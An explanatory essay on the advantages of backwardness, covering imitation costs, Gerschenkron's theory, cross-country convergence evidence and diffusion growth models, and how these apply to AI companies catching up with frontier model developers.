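# Advantages of backwardness: whether followers can cheaply catch up with a technological leader, from industrial economies to AI

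## Leaders, followers and what imitation can save

The advantages of backwardness are the savings available to a country, firm or project that adopts a technology after someone else has developed it. A latecomer can use some of what the pioneer had to discover, so it may spend less and move faster. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the idea famous with his work on the industrialisation of Europe, and economists have since looked for evidence of it in growth statistics, patent records and surveys of firms. People now ask whether followers have the same advantages in artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies spend billions of dollars to reach a result first and rivals have sometimes produced something similar within months.

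The leader is the first firm, country or project to achieve a result. A follower works towards that result knowing that someone has achieved it. The frontier is the best performance anyone has reached at a given date.

Suppose an AI company demonstrates a model that does the work of a research engineer. It lets customers use the model but keeps the method secret. The next day, a rival assigns a team to match it. What does the rival still have to pay for, and how long will it take to catch up?

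### The parts of the leader's bill

In 1981, Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues published what he later described, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, as the first empirical study of imitation costs. They counted spending on applied research, product specification, a prototype or pilot plant, investment in plant and equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing. A leader must also pay to find out whether the goal is possible at all and to try approaches that fail, costs that are easy to forget once a product exists.

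Followers know from the leader's success alone that an approach works, and this knowledge is called proof of feasibility. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of the nuclear bomb in *Information Hazards*. Merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible can make it likelier that someone else will try to build one and succeed. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, calls this the "four minute mile" effect among AI companies. After one company makes a breakthrough, the others realise that they can do it too and put a lot of effort into reimplementing it. How much this saves depends on how much they doubted the approach beforehand. A rival that already expected the method to work and lacked only the chips would save almost nothing, while one whose engineers had dismissed the approach might save years.

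Skipping the leader's failures is harder, because a follower can avoid only the dead ends it can identify. A rival that knows only that the goal is possible may have to search almost as widely as the leader did, though with more confidence of success. Once it knows which approach succeeded, it can skip most of the search. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an AI company can learn this from publications and rumours, by training on data that the leader's models generate, or by studying a model's behaviour to work out how its makers built it.

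Imitators can sometimes learn a design by examining the product. According to Mansfield, without patents they could often have determined the composition of a new drug quickly and at little expense. A manufacturing process is harder to observe from outside. The way an AI model is made is also harder to observe, because customers who query the model over the internet see its answers but learn little about the data or training procedure behind them.

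A follower mostly has to build its own tools and skills. Some of the products in Mansfield's sample cost as much to imitate as to invent, often because the innovator had know-how from long, specialised experience that no patent disclosed. Economists call this tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents do not fully convey. Even written knowledge is useful only to a firm with absorptive capacity, the ability, built through its own research, to understand and use knowledge from outside. A country also needs social capability, meaning the education, institutions and organisation to put borrowed technology to work. These are expensive, and a budget for the copy alone will usually leave them out.

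In principle, imitation saves nothing on the last cost, which is making the product itself. The follower still has to pour its own concrete or train its own model. It may pay less than the leader did because machines and chips get cheaper, but the leader could have saved the same money by waiting. Cost comparisons between leaders and followers often mix savings from imitation with savings from waiting.

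### How an AI company makes a frontier model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts step by step to improve the model's outputs. Its developers need data for it to learn from, algorithms (the procedures by which it learns) and compute (the computing capacity to develop and run models). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. During pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by showing it selected examples or rewarding good outputs. They also teach "reasoning" models at this stage to write out intermediate steps before answering.

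Pre-training and post-training together make up the final training run, which produces a released model. Before that run, companies do experiments at various scales, generate artificial data, and train models that they never release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimated that roughly a tenth of that, or $500 million, went to final training runs. These figures are rough. The total is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year was over, and the cost of individual runs is based on guesses about how many chips ran and for how long.

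A rival would probably have to spend more than a tenth of what the leader spent on compute, even though the final run accounted for only about that share. Some of the other nine tenths went into trial runs, which engineers use to check that a big run will work before they commit to it, and a follower with new machines and a new team needs those as well. Some went into basic research towards later models. Denain and Wu found that two Chinese companies behind the frontier, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs.

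The final training run for a given capability gets cheaper with time, because better algorithms and cleaner data reduce the compute it needs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that developers can also use these improvements to reach greater capability with the same compute. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. Its rate is uncertain. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a fall by a factor of about three each year, whereas MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a factor of 16 or 60, depending on how one averages over capability levels. Barnett adds that researchers need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. A shortage of chips therefore also limits how many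 experiments a follower can run.

Part of a follower's lag is also hard to shorten. Epoch AI imagines a follower that fully understands a rival's secret method on the day of release. It would still have to spend, say, three months training a model, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

### Copying, buying, stealing and inventing again

Studies of imitation count different things, so their results differ. Mansfield counted only legal imitation, including the cost of inventing a way around a patent. A firm that takes a licence also gets the leader's technology, but its main expense is a fee, which reflects bargaining power as much as the difficulty of the work. Theft can avoid nearly all the costs of development. A spy who copies a model's weights skips the search, the design and the final training run, though he still needs chips to run the model and people who can improve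 it.

Independent invention is the biggest problem in interpreting the evidence. A company that matches a breakthrough after three months may have been working on the same idea for two years, in which case the short delay doesn't show how fast a team could catch up if it started only after the breakthrough. Outsiders can seldom tell whether this happened, because companies rarely publish when a project began.

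Followers in AI can also use open-weight models and distillation. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its trained parameters, which are the finished product, but usually doesn't release the data and experiments behind them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can transfer a good deal of ability cheaply, even from a model whose weights are secret, as long as the follower can query it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that developers cannot use distillation directly to advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher model. To pass the leader, a follower must eventually find something new, although Epoch AI notes that catching up first makes this easier.

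### Money, months and distance

People who say that a follower is "close behind" may mean any of several things. The imitation cost ratio is the follower's cost of producing an equivalent result divided by the leader's cost of producing the original. It averaged about 0.65 in Mansfield's sample. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The gap is the difference in capability or productivity between them at a given moment. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped advancing.

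In a fast-moving field, a follower can spend much less than the leader and lag by only a few months, but still be far behind in capability. In an invented example, a leader spends $1 billion to reach a score of 50 on a capability test in January, and a follower reaches 50 in July for $200 million. The cost ratio is 0.2 and the lag is six months. If the leader has climbed to 90 by July, the gap is 40 points. If the leader has only reached 53, the gap is 3 points, although the cost ratio and the lag are the same. The gap equals the lag multiplied by the leader's average rate of improvement during it.

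Now let the leader stop at 90, with the follower gaining five points a month. Simple division gives a catch-up time of eight months. But some of those five points came from the leader, through diffusion, the spread of knowledge or technology from those who have it to those who do not, and the supply runs down as the follower draws near. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works this out with a simple law of motion. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. From an initial gap *G* the follower then needs

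T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months to reach a leader that has stopped. If one of the follower's five monthly points is its own and four are borrowed, *a* is 1 and δ is 0.1, and the formula gives 10 × ln 5, or about 16 months. That is twice the naive answer and well over twice the lag.

In Gan's illustration, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. He took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions that nobody has measured. They are consistent only if diffusion supplies about four fifths of the follower's progress at the start. In the same scenario, both sides may agree to pause while their stock of chips keeps growing. After a year of this, a follower that secretly resumed work would need only 8.6 months to catch up, even though the gap had not changed.

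The formula's weak point is its assumption that borrowing declines steadily as the gap closes. A follower just behind the leader has less to learn, but it may also understand what it sees much better than one far behind. If so, the formula overstates how long it takes to close the last part of the gap.

### Why the length of a lead matters

Economists first became interested in imitation costs because they affect incentives. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a firm may have little reason to invent if rivals can copy its invention for much less than it cost to develop. With AI, the concern is more about how long the leader stays ahead. The first project to build very advanced AI would need a lasting lead if it wanted to slow down and test its systems carefully or, as some writers fear, to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

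A leader considering a pause should look at catch-up time, and on Gan's assumptions the lag understates how much room it has. A government worried about a dangerous capability cares more about the lag before others have it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that capabilities become widely available without restrictions in less than a year, judging by open models that run on a personal computer.

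Following can be much cheaper than leading and still cost billions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026. A tenth of that is about as much as its whole research compute cost in 2024, and few organisations could afford it. Cheap copying also doesn't close the gap if the leader copies too. Epoch AI observes that when both sides gain equally from the same technique, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold.

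The most direct evidence is also the most recent. Reproductions of AI results show how soon a second team achieved the same result and how much help it had, and company accounts show how the money was spent. Test scores show the lag between models, though a follower can train for the test and look better than it is. Surveys of firms estimate the cost ratio directly, but they mostly cover ordinary commercial products and rely on what the firms report. Natural experiments, in which a war or a court order suddenly opened a leader's knowledge to others, provide the cleanest comparisons because they come closest to isolating the value of the knowledge alone. Formal models can't establish the facts, but they show which assumptions make a lead last or disappear. Whole countries provide the longest record, but perhaps the hardest to interpret, since a country that catches up has usually changed its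 schools, banks and government too.

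## Country histories and growth statistics

### From Veblen to Gerschenkron

Germany industrialised after Britain and became its rival within a few decades. The American economist Thorstein Veblen tried to explain how in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915). He argued that the Germans could adopt the machine industry Britain had developed over several generations without the outdated equipment and habits that had grown up around it. One of his examples was the British goods wagon, which was small because early railways were small. Larger wagons would have been cheaper to run by Veblen's time, but the sidings and terminals all fitted the old ones, so no railway could profitably switch alone. A country that built its railways later could choose a better wagon size from the start.

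The example combines two savings: German industrialists skipped much of the search for a workable technique and avoided the cost of scrapping or working around old plant. Copying explains only the first, since anyone who builds on an empty site avoids the old plant, including a leader that opens a new factory. Veblen also thought that borrowers had an intellectual advantage. A technique reached them as something closer to a general principle, without the customs that had limited its use in its home country, so they might find it easier to improve or put to new uses.

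Gerschenkron made observations of this kind into a theory in a 1952 essay, "Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective", which he reprinted as the opening chapter of a book with the same title (Gerschenkron, 1962). The essay starts from Marx's remark that less developed countries can see a picture of their future in more developed ones. He thought this was half true. Germany did follow England in industrializing, but its backwardness changed both how fast it industrialized and what kind of industry it built.

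The argument has five steps:

1. The leading countries have accumulated a stock of techniques that a backward country can use without inventing them again.
2. The further behind a country is, the more it stands to gain by using them.
3. It cannot simply repeat what the leader did, because it lacks things that the leader had at the start, such as private savings, experienced entrepreneurs and skilled workers.
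4. Other institutions can sometimes stand in for what is missing.
5. Where they do, industry grows in a sudden spurt, and it grows faster the more backward the country was.

Gerschenkron used "tension" for the contrast between a country's actual condition and what it could achieve with techniques already in use elsewhere. Fishlow (2003), an economist who reviewed Gerschenkron's book four decades after it appeared, explains that this tension takes a political form and leads people to create new institutions. Backwardness can thus help to produce its own remedy, though nothing guarantees that the remedy will work.

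Gerschenkron's main cases were England, Germany and Russia. English factory owners raised most of their capital from their own firms and industries. German firms needed more capital at once to build larger plants, and large banks supplied it. Alston and Mueller (2016), in *Economic Backwardness and Catching Up*, note that German banks took a direct part in the industries they financed, whereas French banks mostly lent money. Russian banks were too primitive to finance industry in the late nineteenth century, so the state raised the money by taxing its citizens, directly or indirectly. Gerschenkron expected Russian banks to take over from the state and firms to eventually finance themselves, but the revolution of 1917 interrupted the process.

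He also thought that a backward country needed some enthusiasm for industry. People had to believe that their best days were still to come, because the promise of profit or of a better use of resources would not be enough to overcome routine and prejudice.

*The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages* (Lin, 2016) lists the regularities Gerschenkron drew from his cases. The more backward the country, the more suddenly its industry took off and the faster its manufacturing grew. More backward countries also had larger plants and firms, and their factories concentrated more on producers' goods, such as steel and machinery, than on consumer goods. Their populations had to hold down consumption. Banks or the state played a larger and more coercive role, and farmers were less likely to provide a growing market for industrial products.

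Gerschenkron argued that latecomers with plenty of cheap labour still emphasised heavy industry because peasants did not make a ready industrial workforce. Reliable factory workers were scarce, which gave owners a reason to buy labour-saving machines. The newest techniques also gave a latecomer its best chance of competing with an established rival. He cited German blast furnaces, which soon surpassed English ones, and those of southern Russia, which later began to surpass the German.

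Gerschenkron argued that the advantage depends on a country finding substitutes for what it lacks, so he did not claim that poor countries tend to catch up. He also did not claim that catching up is cheap. A country might save most of the cost of discovery and still have to give up a large share of its consumption for decades to pay for factories and machinery. He did not estimate the imitation cost ratio or give a reason to expect a follower to overtake the leader.

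Part of Gerschenkron's theory is difficult to refute because it relies on substitutes. Historians can usually find some institution that helped a backward country industrialise, and if a country didn't industrialise, they can say that the substitutes were missing. His predictions about growth rates and types of industry are easier to check.

### Did the European pattern hold?

Barsby (1969), in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, made what he believed was the first quantitative test. It covered France, Germany, Denmark, Sweden, Italy and Russia, but excluded England because, as the pioneer, it had no one to borrow from. He made three rankings of the countries' backwardness, based on income per head, the share of workers in farming (both relative to England's at the same date), and how late the industrial spurt began. He compared these rankings with the growth of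 manufacturing, the share of producers' goods in output and the growth of farm productivity over the following ten and twenty years. He had too little data to test the predictions about plant size and consumption.

Barsby's results supported the predictions about manufacturing growth and producers' goods but not the one about farming, according to a prize-winning school essay by Edan Gardiner (2022), *How far can Gerschenkron's theory of Economic Backwardness be applied...*, which summarises both of Barsby's papers. This support is modest because, with only six countries, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and one misdated spurt could change the result. Barsby also warned that the measures of backwardness were his own and that Gerschenkron might have got different results.

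Barsby also found that the later a country's spurt began, the higher the share of producers' goods in its manufacturing already was at the start, with a rank correlation of 0.94. He concluded that late starters had been absorbing modern technology gradually before they industrialised rapidly. If so, growth statistics make the borrowing look more sudden than it was, because they miss much of the preparation before the boom.

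Gerschenkron's account implies that banks mattered most in moderately backward countries, because England didn't need them to guide industry and the most backward countries needed the state. Good (1973) tested this in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization* by comparing bank assets with national product in eight countries, at the start of each country's industrial spurt and twenty years later. The ratio of assets to product grew by 6.3 per cent a year in Germany and 4.8 per cent in Belgium, against 2.4 per cent in England and 1.3 per cent in Russia. France was the exception among the moderately backward countries, at 2 per cent.

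The size of the banks suggests the opposite, since German bank assets had reached only 16 per cent of national product after twenty years, compared with 30 per cent in England, 23 per cent in Russia and 74 per cent in Sweden. Bankers in the most backward countries had built up their businesses well before the spurt. German bank assets may have grown fast only because small banks were struggling to keep up with industry. Good also suggests that German bankers mattered for the guidance they gave firms, which a ratio of assets to output can't measure.

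The pattern does not seem to hold outside Europe. In *Great Spurts and the Experience of Non-European Countries* (1973), Barsby tried to extend his test to countries outside Europe and concluded that he could not. Gerschenkron had warned in 1967 that the attempt would probably fail because societies, politics, resources and the available technology differ too much. Gardiner repeated the exercise with China, Brazil, Australia, South Africa and India, and found no consistent relationship.

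He dates the start of China's spurt to 1980 and India's to 1982, when both countries were very poor relative to the United States. Over the next ten years, manufacturing output rose by about 360 per cent in China and by 39 per cent in India. He attributes India's slow growth partly to rules that made it almost impossible to close a factory or dismiss workers and that reserved most labour-intensive industries for small firms. His data cover only five countries with disputed starting dates, so they are weak evidence, but the contrast between China and India illustrates how little backwardness alone predicts about growth.

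Fishlow admired Gerschenkron's theory for making explicit, testable predictions. But he thought it gave too little attention to the classes and interests that compete to control an interventionist state, although Gerschenkron had written a book about the political power of German landowners. He also objected that Gerschenkron treated Austria as a failure but gave failures no central place in the theory. He added that education and international trade matter more to poor countries today than they did through much of the nineteenth century. Fishlow concluded that what helps a latecomer in one setting may hold it back in another.

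A growth spurt can look faster when output is valued at early prices than at later ones. In a 1951 study of Soviet machinery, Gerschenkron showed that the official statistics overstated growth because they valued output at 1926–27 prices. Industrialisation makes new goods cheap, and factories expand most where prices fall most, so early prices give too much weight to the goods whose output grows fastest.

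### Convergence and the choice of countries

By the 1980s, economists could test a simpler idea on longer records. If followers can borrow technology, countries that start with low productivity should grow faster than those that start high, and their levels should converge. Abramovitz (1986) explains why in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*. When a leader replaces an old machine, it gains only the technical progress made since it bought that machine. A follower's machine was already out of date when new, so replacing it with the best available raises productivity more. As the follower's equipment improves, these gains shrink and its growth slows.

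A follower that borrows technology can also grow for other reasons. High returns on modern equipment encourage investment. Firms can reorganise work without buying anything, and underemployed farm workers can move to more productive jobs. This makes it harder to know how much of the growth came from borrowed technology.

The economist Angus Maddison compiled estimates of output per hour for 16 industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. William Baumol used them in *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare* (1986) and found that the least productive countries in 1870 grew fastest. Output per hour in 1870 alone accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in growth over the period. In a broader set of countries after 1950, he found convergence among the industrialised ones but not among the poorest.

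Bradford De Long (1988) objected that the long-run result was largely due to how the sample was chosen. Maddison had good historical data for these countries because they were rich by the 1970s. If a researcher picks countries that all ended up rich, those that began poor must have grown quickly. The sample leaves out countries that looked promising in 1870 but did not become rich.

De Long instead chose countries by their income in 1870, taking all those at least as rich as Finland, the second-poorest in Baumol's group. This added Argentina, Chile, East Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain, and dropped Japan. He then regressed the growth in log income per head from 1870 to 1979 on log income per head in 1870. A slope of −1 would mean that the initial differences had vanished by 1979, and zero would mean no tendency to converge. The slope was −0.995 for Baumol's sample and −0.566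 for De Long's.

Some of the remaining evidence of convergence may also have been an illusion. If a historian underestimates a country's income in 1870, the country seems to start poorer and grow faster than it did, which can look like convergence. De Long calculated that errors of around 15 per cent in the 1870 figures would be enough to remove the remaining evidence. Errors of that size are quite plausible for nineteenth-century incomes.

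Abramovitz used the same 16 countries as Baumol, so his correlation of −0.97 between initial productivity and later growth is not independent evidence. He acknowledged that his sample was biased because every country in it had succeeded, and he thought a wider group was unlikely to show the same tendency. His paper is more useful for separating two things that people call convergence. The followers became much more alike, with the spread of their productivity levels, divided by the average, falling from 0.5 in 1870 to 0.15 in 1979. But on average they made no net gain on the United States in more than a century.

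Some countries fell back while others rose. In Maddison's figures, Australian output per hour fell from 186 per cent of the American level in 1870 to 102 per cent in 1913, and British output per hour fell from 114 to 81 per cent. Australia had started with abundant land and minerals per worker, so its relative decline is weak evidence about borrowed technology.

The United States had advantages that its followers could not simply copy. The most productive techniques of the period suited large markets and used a lot of capital and raw materials but saved labour. America had abundant resources and a large, growing population with similar tastes. A European firm that fully understood an American factory could still have earned less from an identical one. Abramovitz saw this as a flaw in the simple theory, which assumes that followers can make equally good use of whatever path the leader takes.

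The rank correlation between initial productivity and growth also varied by period. It was −0.59 from 1870 to 1913. It was +0.48 from 1938 to 1950, when war did the most damage to the countries that were already poorer, and −0.92 from 1950 to 1979. Followers had a backlog of techniques to borrow in all three periods, so the backlog alone can't explain why they used it so much better after the Second World War.

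### Social capability

Abramovitz's explanation was social capability, a term he took from Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky's work on Japan. The problems that keep a country from developing modern methods, such as poor schooling or weak institutions, usually make it harder to borrow those methods too. He therefore restated the theory to say that a country can grow fastest when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced".

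Abramovitz thought a country's ability to catch up depended partly on technical education, experience of running large organisations, and financial markets that could raise capital for them. The country also needed to let new firms compete with established interests. After 1945, western Europe and Japan had much of this ability and a large productivity gap to close, which the war had widened by 39 per cent on average between 1938 and 1950. Defeat and reconstruction had weakened some monopolies, trade was opening up, and people leaving farms or arriving from poorer countries supplied labour. Abramovitz thought this combination of opportunity, ability and favourable conditions was exceptional.

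Abramovitz acknowledged that nobody knew exactly what social capability was or how to measure it. Years of education can serve as a rough proxy among western countries, but institutions are harder to compare. A researcher can therefore end up reasoning in a circle, by seeing that a country caught up, inferring that it had social capability, and then citing that capability as the reason it caught up. To avoid this, researchers have to measure social capability before the growth happens.

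Governments cannot easily copy a successful country's institutions. Alston and Mueller compare development to a search through possible sets of institutions. Ten features, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations, and the value of one feature may depend on the others. A successful country shows that development is possible and gives others an example to study, but an outsider can't tell which of its features were necessary. Its institutions may also work badly elsewhere.

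Countries that were poorer than the United States in 1950 have not reliably caught up. Lin compares each country's income per head with that of the United States. South Korea rose from 9 per cent of the American level in 1950 to 63 per cent in 2008, and Taiwan from 10 to 67 per cent. Over the same period, Argentina fell from 52 to 35 per cent and Venezuela from 78 to 34 per cent. Only 28 economies in his main table gained more than ten percentage points, and many of them were in Europe. The share of countries at or below a tenth of the American level stayed near 40 per cent.

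Several successful followers also stopped gaining long before they reached the leader. In Lin's figures, Japan's income per head rose from 20 per cent of the American level in 1950 to 72 per cent in 1980, and was at 73 per cent in 2008. France and Germany lost ground after 1980. Running out of techniques to borrow would explain this, but so would shorter working hours or an ageing population, since the figures measure income per head and not how far each country was from the technological frontier.

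Lin also describes governments' deliberate attempts to create substitutes. After the war, many developing countries restricted imports, held down interest rates and directed capital into large-scale heavy industry, measures resembling those Gerschenkron had described in the most backward parts of Europe. Growth was often rapid at first, but long stagnation and frequent crises followed. Lin has a stake in this verdict because he proposes a different development policy, but the episode is hard to reconcile with the view that a determined state can replace whatever a country lacks.

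Some evidence suggests that moderate backwardness is easier to overcome than severe backwardness. *Backwardness, industrialisation and economic development in Europe*, a study of European industries from 1963 to 2011, found some convergence, mostly in mildly backward countries. Very backward regions such as the Balkans had difficulty catching up, though European Union membership helped the poorer economies in particular. Lewis, Davies and colleagues (2012) likewise warn in *Technology and the transformation of the Soviet economy* that a country may seem able to borrow technology ready-made and then struggle to absorb it.

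Social capability can also change during catch-up. Abramovitz thought that people learn to adapt their institutions as they gain experience with modern industry. Their consumption also comes to resemble the leader's, which makes the leader's techniques more suitable for them. So a country might find borrowing easier as it gets closer to the leader, even though there is less left to borrow. Gan's formula does not include this possibility.

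### Faster convergence in factories

Countries as a whole may fail to converge even if some of their industries do. In *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (2013), Dani Rodrik studied output per worker in the manufacturing industries of 118 countries over recent decades. He did not adjust for schooling, policy or institutions, which is what "unconditional" means, and found that output per worker grew faster in industries further from the frontier. The convergence rate was 2.9 per cent a year in his main estimate and between 2 and 3 per cent in most others.

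This rate, β, is the share of the remaining gap that closes each year, with the gap measured in logarithms. After *t* years, a fraction

e^(−βt)

of the gap remains, so half of it closes in ln 2/β years. At 2.9 per cent this takes about 24 years. Halving the gap in this sense would bring an industry from a tenth of the frontier's productivity to about a third. At the start, it would be growing roughly 6.7 percentage points a year faster than an industry at the frontier.

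Factories may converge more easily than whole economies because they often use similar machines and face foreign competition. Rodrik attributes the lack of convergence in national incomes to manufacturing's small and slowly growing share of employment in poor countries. A country can have a productive car plant while most of its people work on small farms or in informal shops.

Rodrik's data cover only formal manufacturing, so they leave out many small and unproductive workshops. They also don't show how a factory improved. Some factories in poor countries belong to foreign companies that brought their own technology, so local firms didn't have to copy it. Other factories raised output per worker by buying more machines of a kind they already had. Rodrik's estimate is good evidence that manufacturing productivity can catch up under many different governments, but weaker evidence that local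 firms can cheaply reproduce what others have invented.

More recently, whole economies have also begun to converge. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, repeated the standard tests with 25 more years of data. Between 1985 and 1995, poor countries were still falling behind by roughly 0.5 per cent a year on the same kind of measure. By 2005–2015 they were converging at about 0.7 per cent a year. At that rate, closing half the gap would take about a century, four times as long as in the factories Rodrik studied.

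Part of the change came from slower growth in the leading countries, which narrows the gap even if followers get no better at learning. The poorer countries also grew faster, and during the same years their education, policies and institutions became more like those of rich countries. That would fit Abramovitz's view, but it doesn't prove that the reforms caused the growth. Kremer, Willis and You found that, after controlling for a country's income, several policies and institutions predicted growth much less well than they had in the 1990s. The period was also short and included a commodity boom that helped many poor exporters.

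### When a technology arrives and how widely people use it

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn tracked the spread of technologies more directly in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). Their data covered 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, electricity, telephones and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn estimated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

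They had to infer many of the dates, because records often begin after a technology is already in use. Their model assumes that use rises steeply soon after a technology arrives and more gradually later, so the curvature of a country's usage over time indicates how long ago it started. The estimate may be wrong if something else changes the shape of the curve, such as a war that interrupts the building of railways.

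An early start is worth less if few people go on to use the technology. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri used data on 25 technologies to measure how late each one arrived in a country separately from how intensively it was used. In their model, a longer adoption lag shifts a country's usage curve to the right, while lower intensity of use shifts it down. They found that over two centuries, adoption lags in poor and rich countries had converged but intensity of use had diverged. Poor countries received newer technologies with less delay than older ones, but their use of the newer ones was further below that of rich countries.

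This helps explain how technology could spread faster while incomes grew apart. In their calculations, slow adoption accounts for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use accounts for the divergence in the twentieth. A few telephones in the capital count as the arrival of the telephone, but they do little for productivity in the rest of the country. A country can therefore adopt a technology soon after the leader and still use it far less, even if everyone there has heard of it and could buy it.

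An adoption lag also differs from a follower's lag behind a leader in making the technology. A country that imports its first locomotive has adopted the railway, but its engineers may be decades from building a locomotive. Conversely, a country might know how to make something but choose not to because wages are low or few customers want it. The 45-year average includes delays caused by a lack of knowledge, money or interest.

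### Why growth figures can't price a copy

National statistics are reasonable evidence about which countries caught up and what else was true of them at the time. They cover long periods, and recent samples include failures as well as successes. They are less reliable for estimating how much cheaper it is to copy a technology than to invent it because, as Abramovitz pointed out, output per hour also depends on natural resources, the amount of capital and the size of the market. South Korea's rise reflects decades of schooling and investment as well as borrowed techniques, and much of that spending would have been necessary even if every foreign firm had given away its designs.

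Some of this spending also bought things that no imitation budget would include. An engineer trained to build ships may later help to build cars, and a port serves every industry that exports. Imitation looks extremely expensive if these costs are charged to the first technology a country copied, and almost free if they are left out. Growth regressions contain no cost data, so nobody can calculate an imitation cost ratio from them.

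## Growth models

Growth statistics can show whether a follower caught up or stalled, but not what would have happened if the leader had moved faster or copying had been cheaper. Economists use formal models to study those cases. Small differences in a model's assumptions determine whether the follower catches up, settles at a fixed distance behind the leader or falls further behind every year.

### Closing a fixed share of the gap

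The standard model of catching up began as a theory of education. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, noted that better-educated American farmers adopted useful innovations earlier. They thought these farmers could judge a new method from what they read, while less educated farmers sensibly waited until someone they knew had succeeded with it.

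In their model, T is the level of technology that would be in use if every known technique spread instantly, and A is the level actually in use. The frontier T grows at a constant rate g. A rises each year by a fraction φ of the distance that remains, and φ is higher where people are better educated:

dA/dt = φ(T − A)

Later economists applied the equation to countries, with the leading country as T and a follower as A. In this version the follower does no research of its own, so all its progress comes from diffusion.

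Let x stand for A/T, the follower's level as a share of the frontier. Borrowing raises x by φ(1 − x) a year, while the growth of the frontier lowers it by gx:

dx/dt = φ(1 − x) − gx

A follower far behind borrows a lot and gains on the leader. As x rises it borrows less and loses more, until the two terms balance at

A/T = φ/(φ + g)

From then on the follower grows exactly as fast as the leader and never draws level. Its lag, *w*, is the time since the frontier stood at A. The frontier was at T × e^(−gw) *w* years ago, and setting this equal to A gives

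w = ln(1 + g/φ)/g

The table shows this for a slow-moving frontier, such as a national economy's, and for two much faster ones. A pure borrower never fully catches up with a leader that has stopped advancing, so the last column gives the time it needs to come within 1 per cent.

| φ (a year) | g (a year) | A/T | Lag | Time to come within 1% of a leader that stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 9.1 years | 28 years |
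| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 4.9 months | 21 months |
| 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 3.7 months | 25 months |

When g rises from 1 to 3, the lag shortens from 4.9 months to 3.7, but the follower drops from two thirds of the leader's level to two fifths. The gap widens because the leader advances more in 3.7 months at the faster pace than in 4.9 months at the slower one. Someone who tracked only the lag would think the follower was gaining, although it would now need longer to catch a leader that stopped.

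The lag shortens only because the frontier grows by a constant percentage. If the leader added a fixed amount each year, the lag would be 1/φ however fast the leader moved (six months when φ is 2), but the gap would still be proportional to the leader's speed. Gan's formula for catch-up time also assumes linear progress but adds some research by the follower, which is why his follower can catch up completely.

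Nelson and Phelps also tried a simpler model in which the follower is always a fixed number of years behind and education shortens the delay. They were dissatisfied with it because people should adopt new techniques faster when the unused ones are more profitable. The result of their preferred model depends on φ staying constant however far behind the follower is. A follower with an unchanged φ that grew more slowly than the leader decade after decade would contradict this result, as would a frontier that sped up without followers falling to a lower share of its level. Either case is hard to establish because nobody observes φ directly and almost any single history is consistent with some value of it. As with social capability, a researcher has to measure beforehand whatever determines φ.

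### When copying gets dearer

*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin 1995, published in a journal in 1997) treats copying as a costly decision, which the Nelson–Phelps model does not. The leading country invents new products and the follower copies them, because copying is cheaper than inventing "over some range". The follower starts with whatever is easiest to copy. As the stock of uncopied products shrinks, each further copy costs more, and the follower's growth slows.

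*Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) gives a simplified version. If the follower makes a share B of the leader's products, copying one more costs ηB^σ, where η sets the overall cost level and σ sets how steeply the cost rises with B. The follower's growth rate is P/(ηB^σ), where P is the amount it invests per existing product.

Suppose σ is 1, P/η is 0.015 and the leader grows at 2 per cent a year. A follower with a quarter of the leader's products grows at 6 per cent a year. Its growth slows to 3 per cent when it has half of them and to 2 per cent when it has three quarters, at which point it stops catching up. Copying another product then costs three times as much as it did at the start.

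In this model, the imitation cost ratio rises as a follower approaches the frontier, so the follower may never catch up even if its average ratio is low. The result depends entirely on this rise. A researcher could test whether the cost rises this way by comparing what followers at different distances from the frontier pay for similar copies. Surveys such as Mansfield's measured the ratio for particular products, which doesn't establish how it changes as one follower gets closer.

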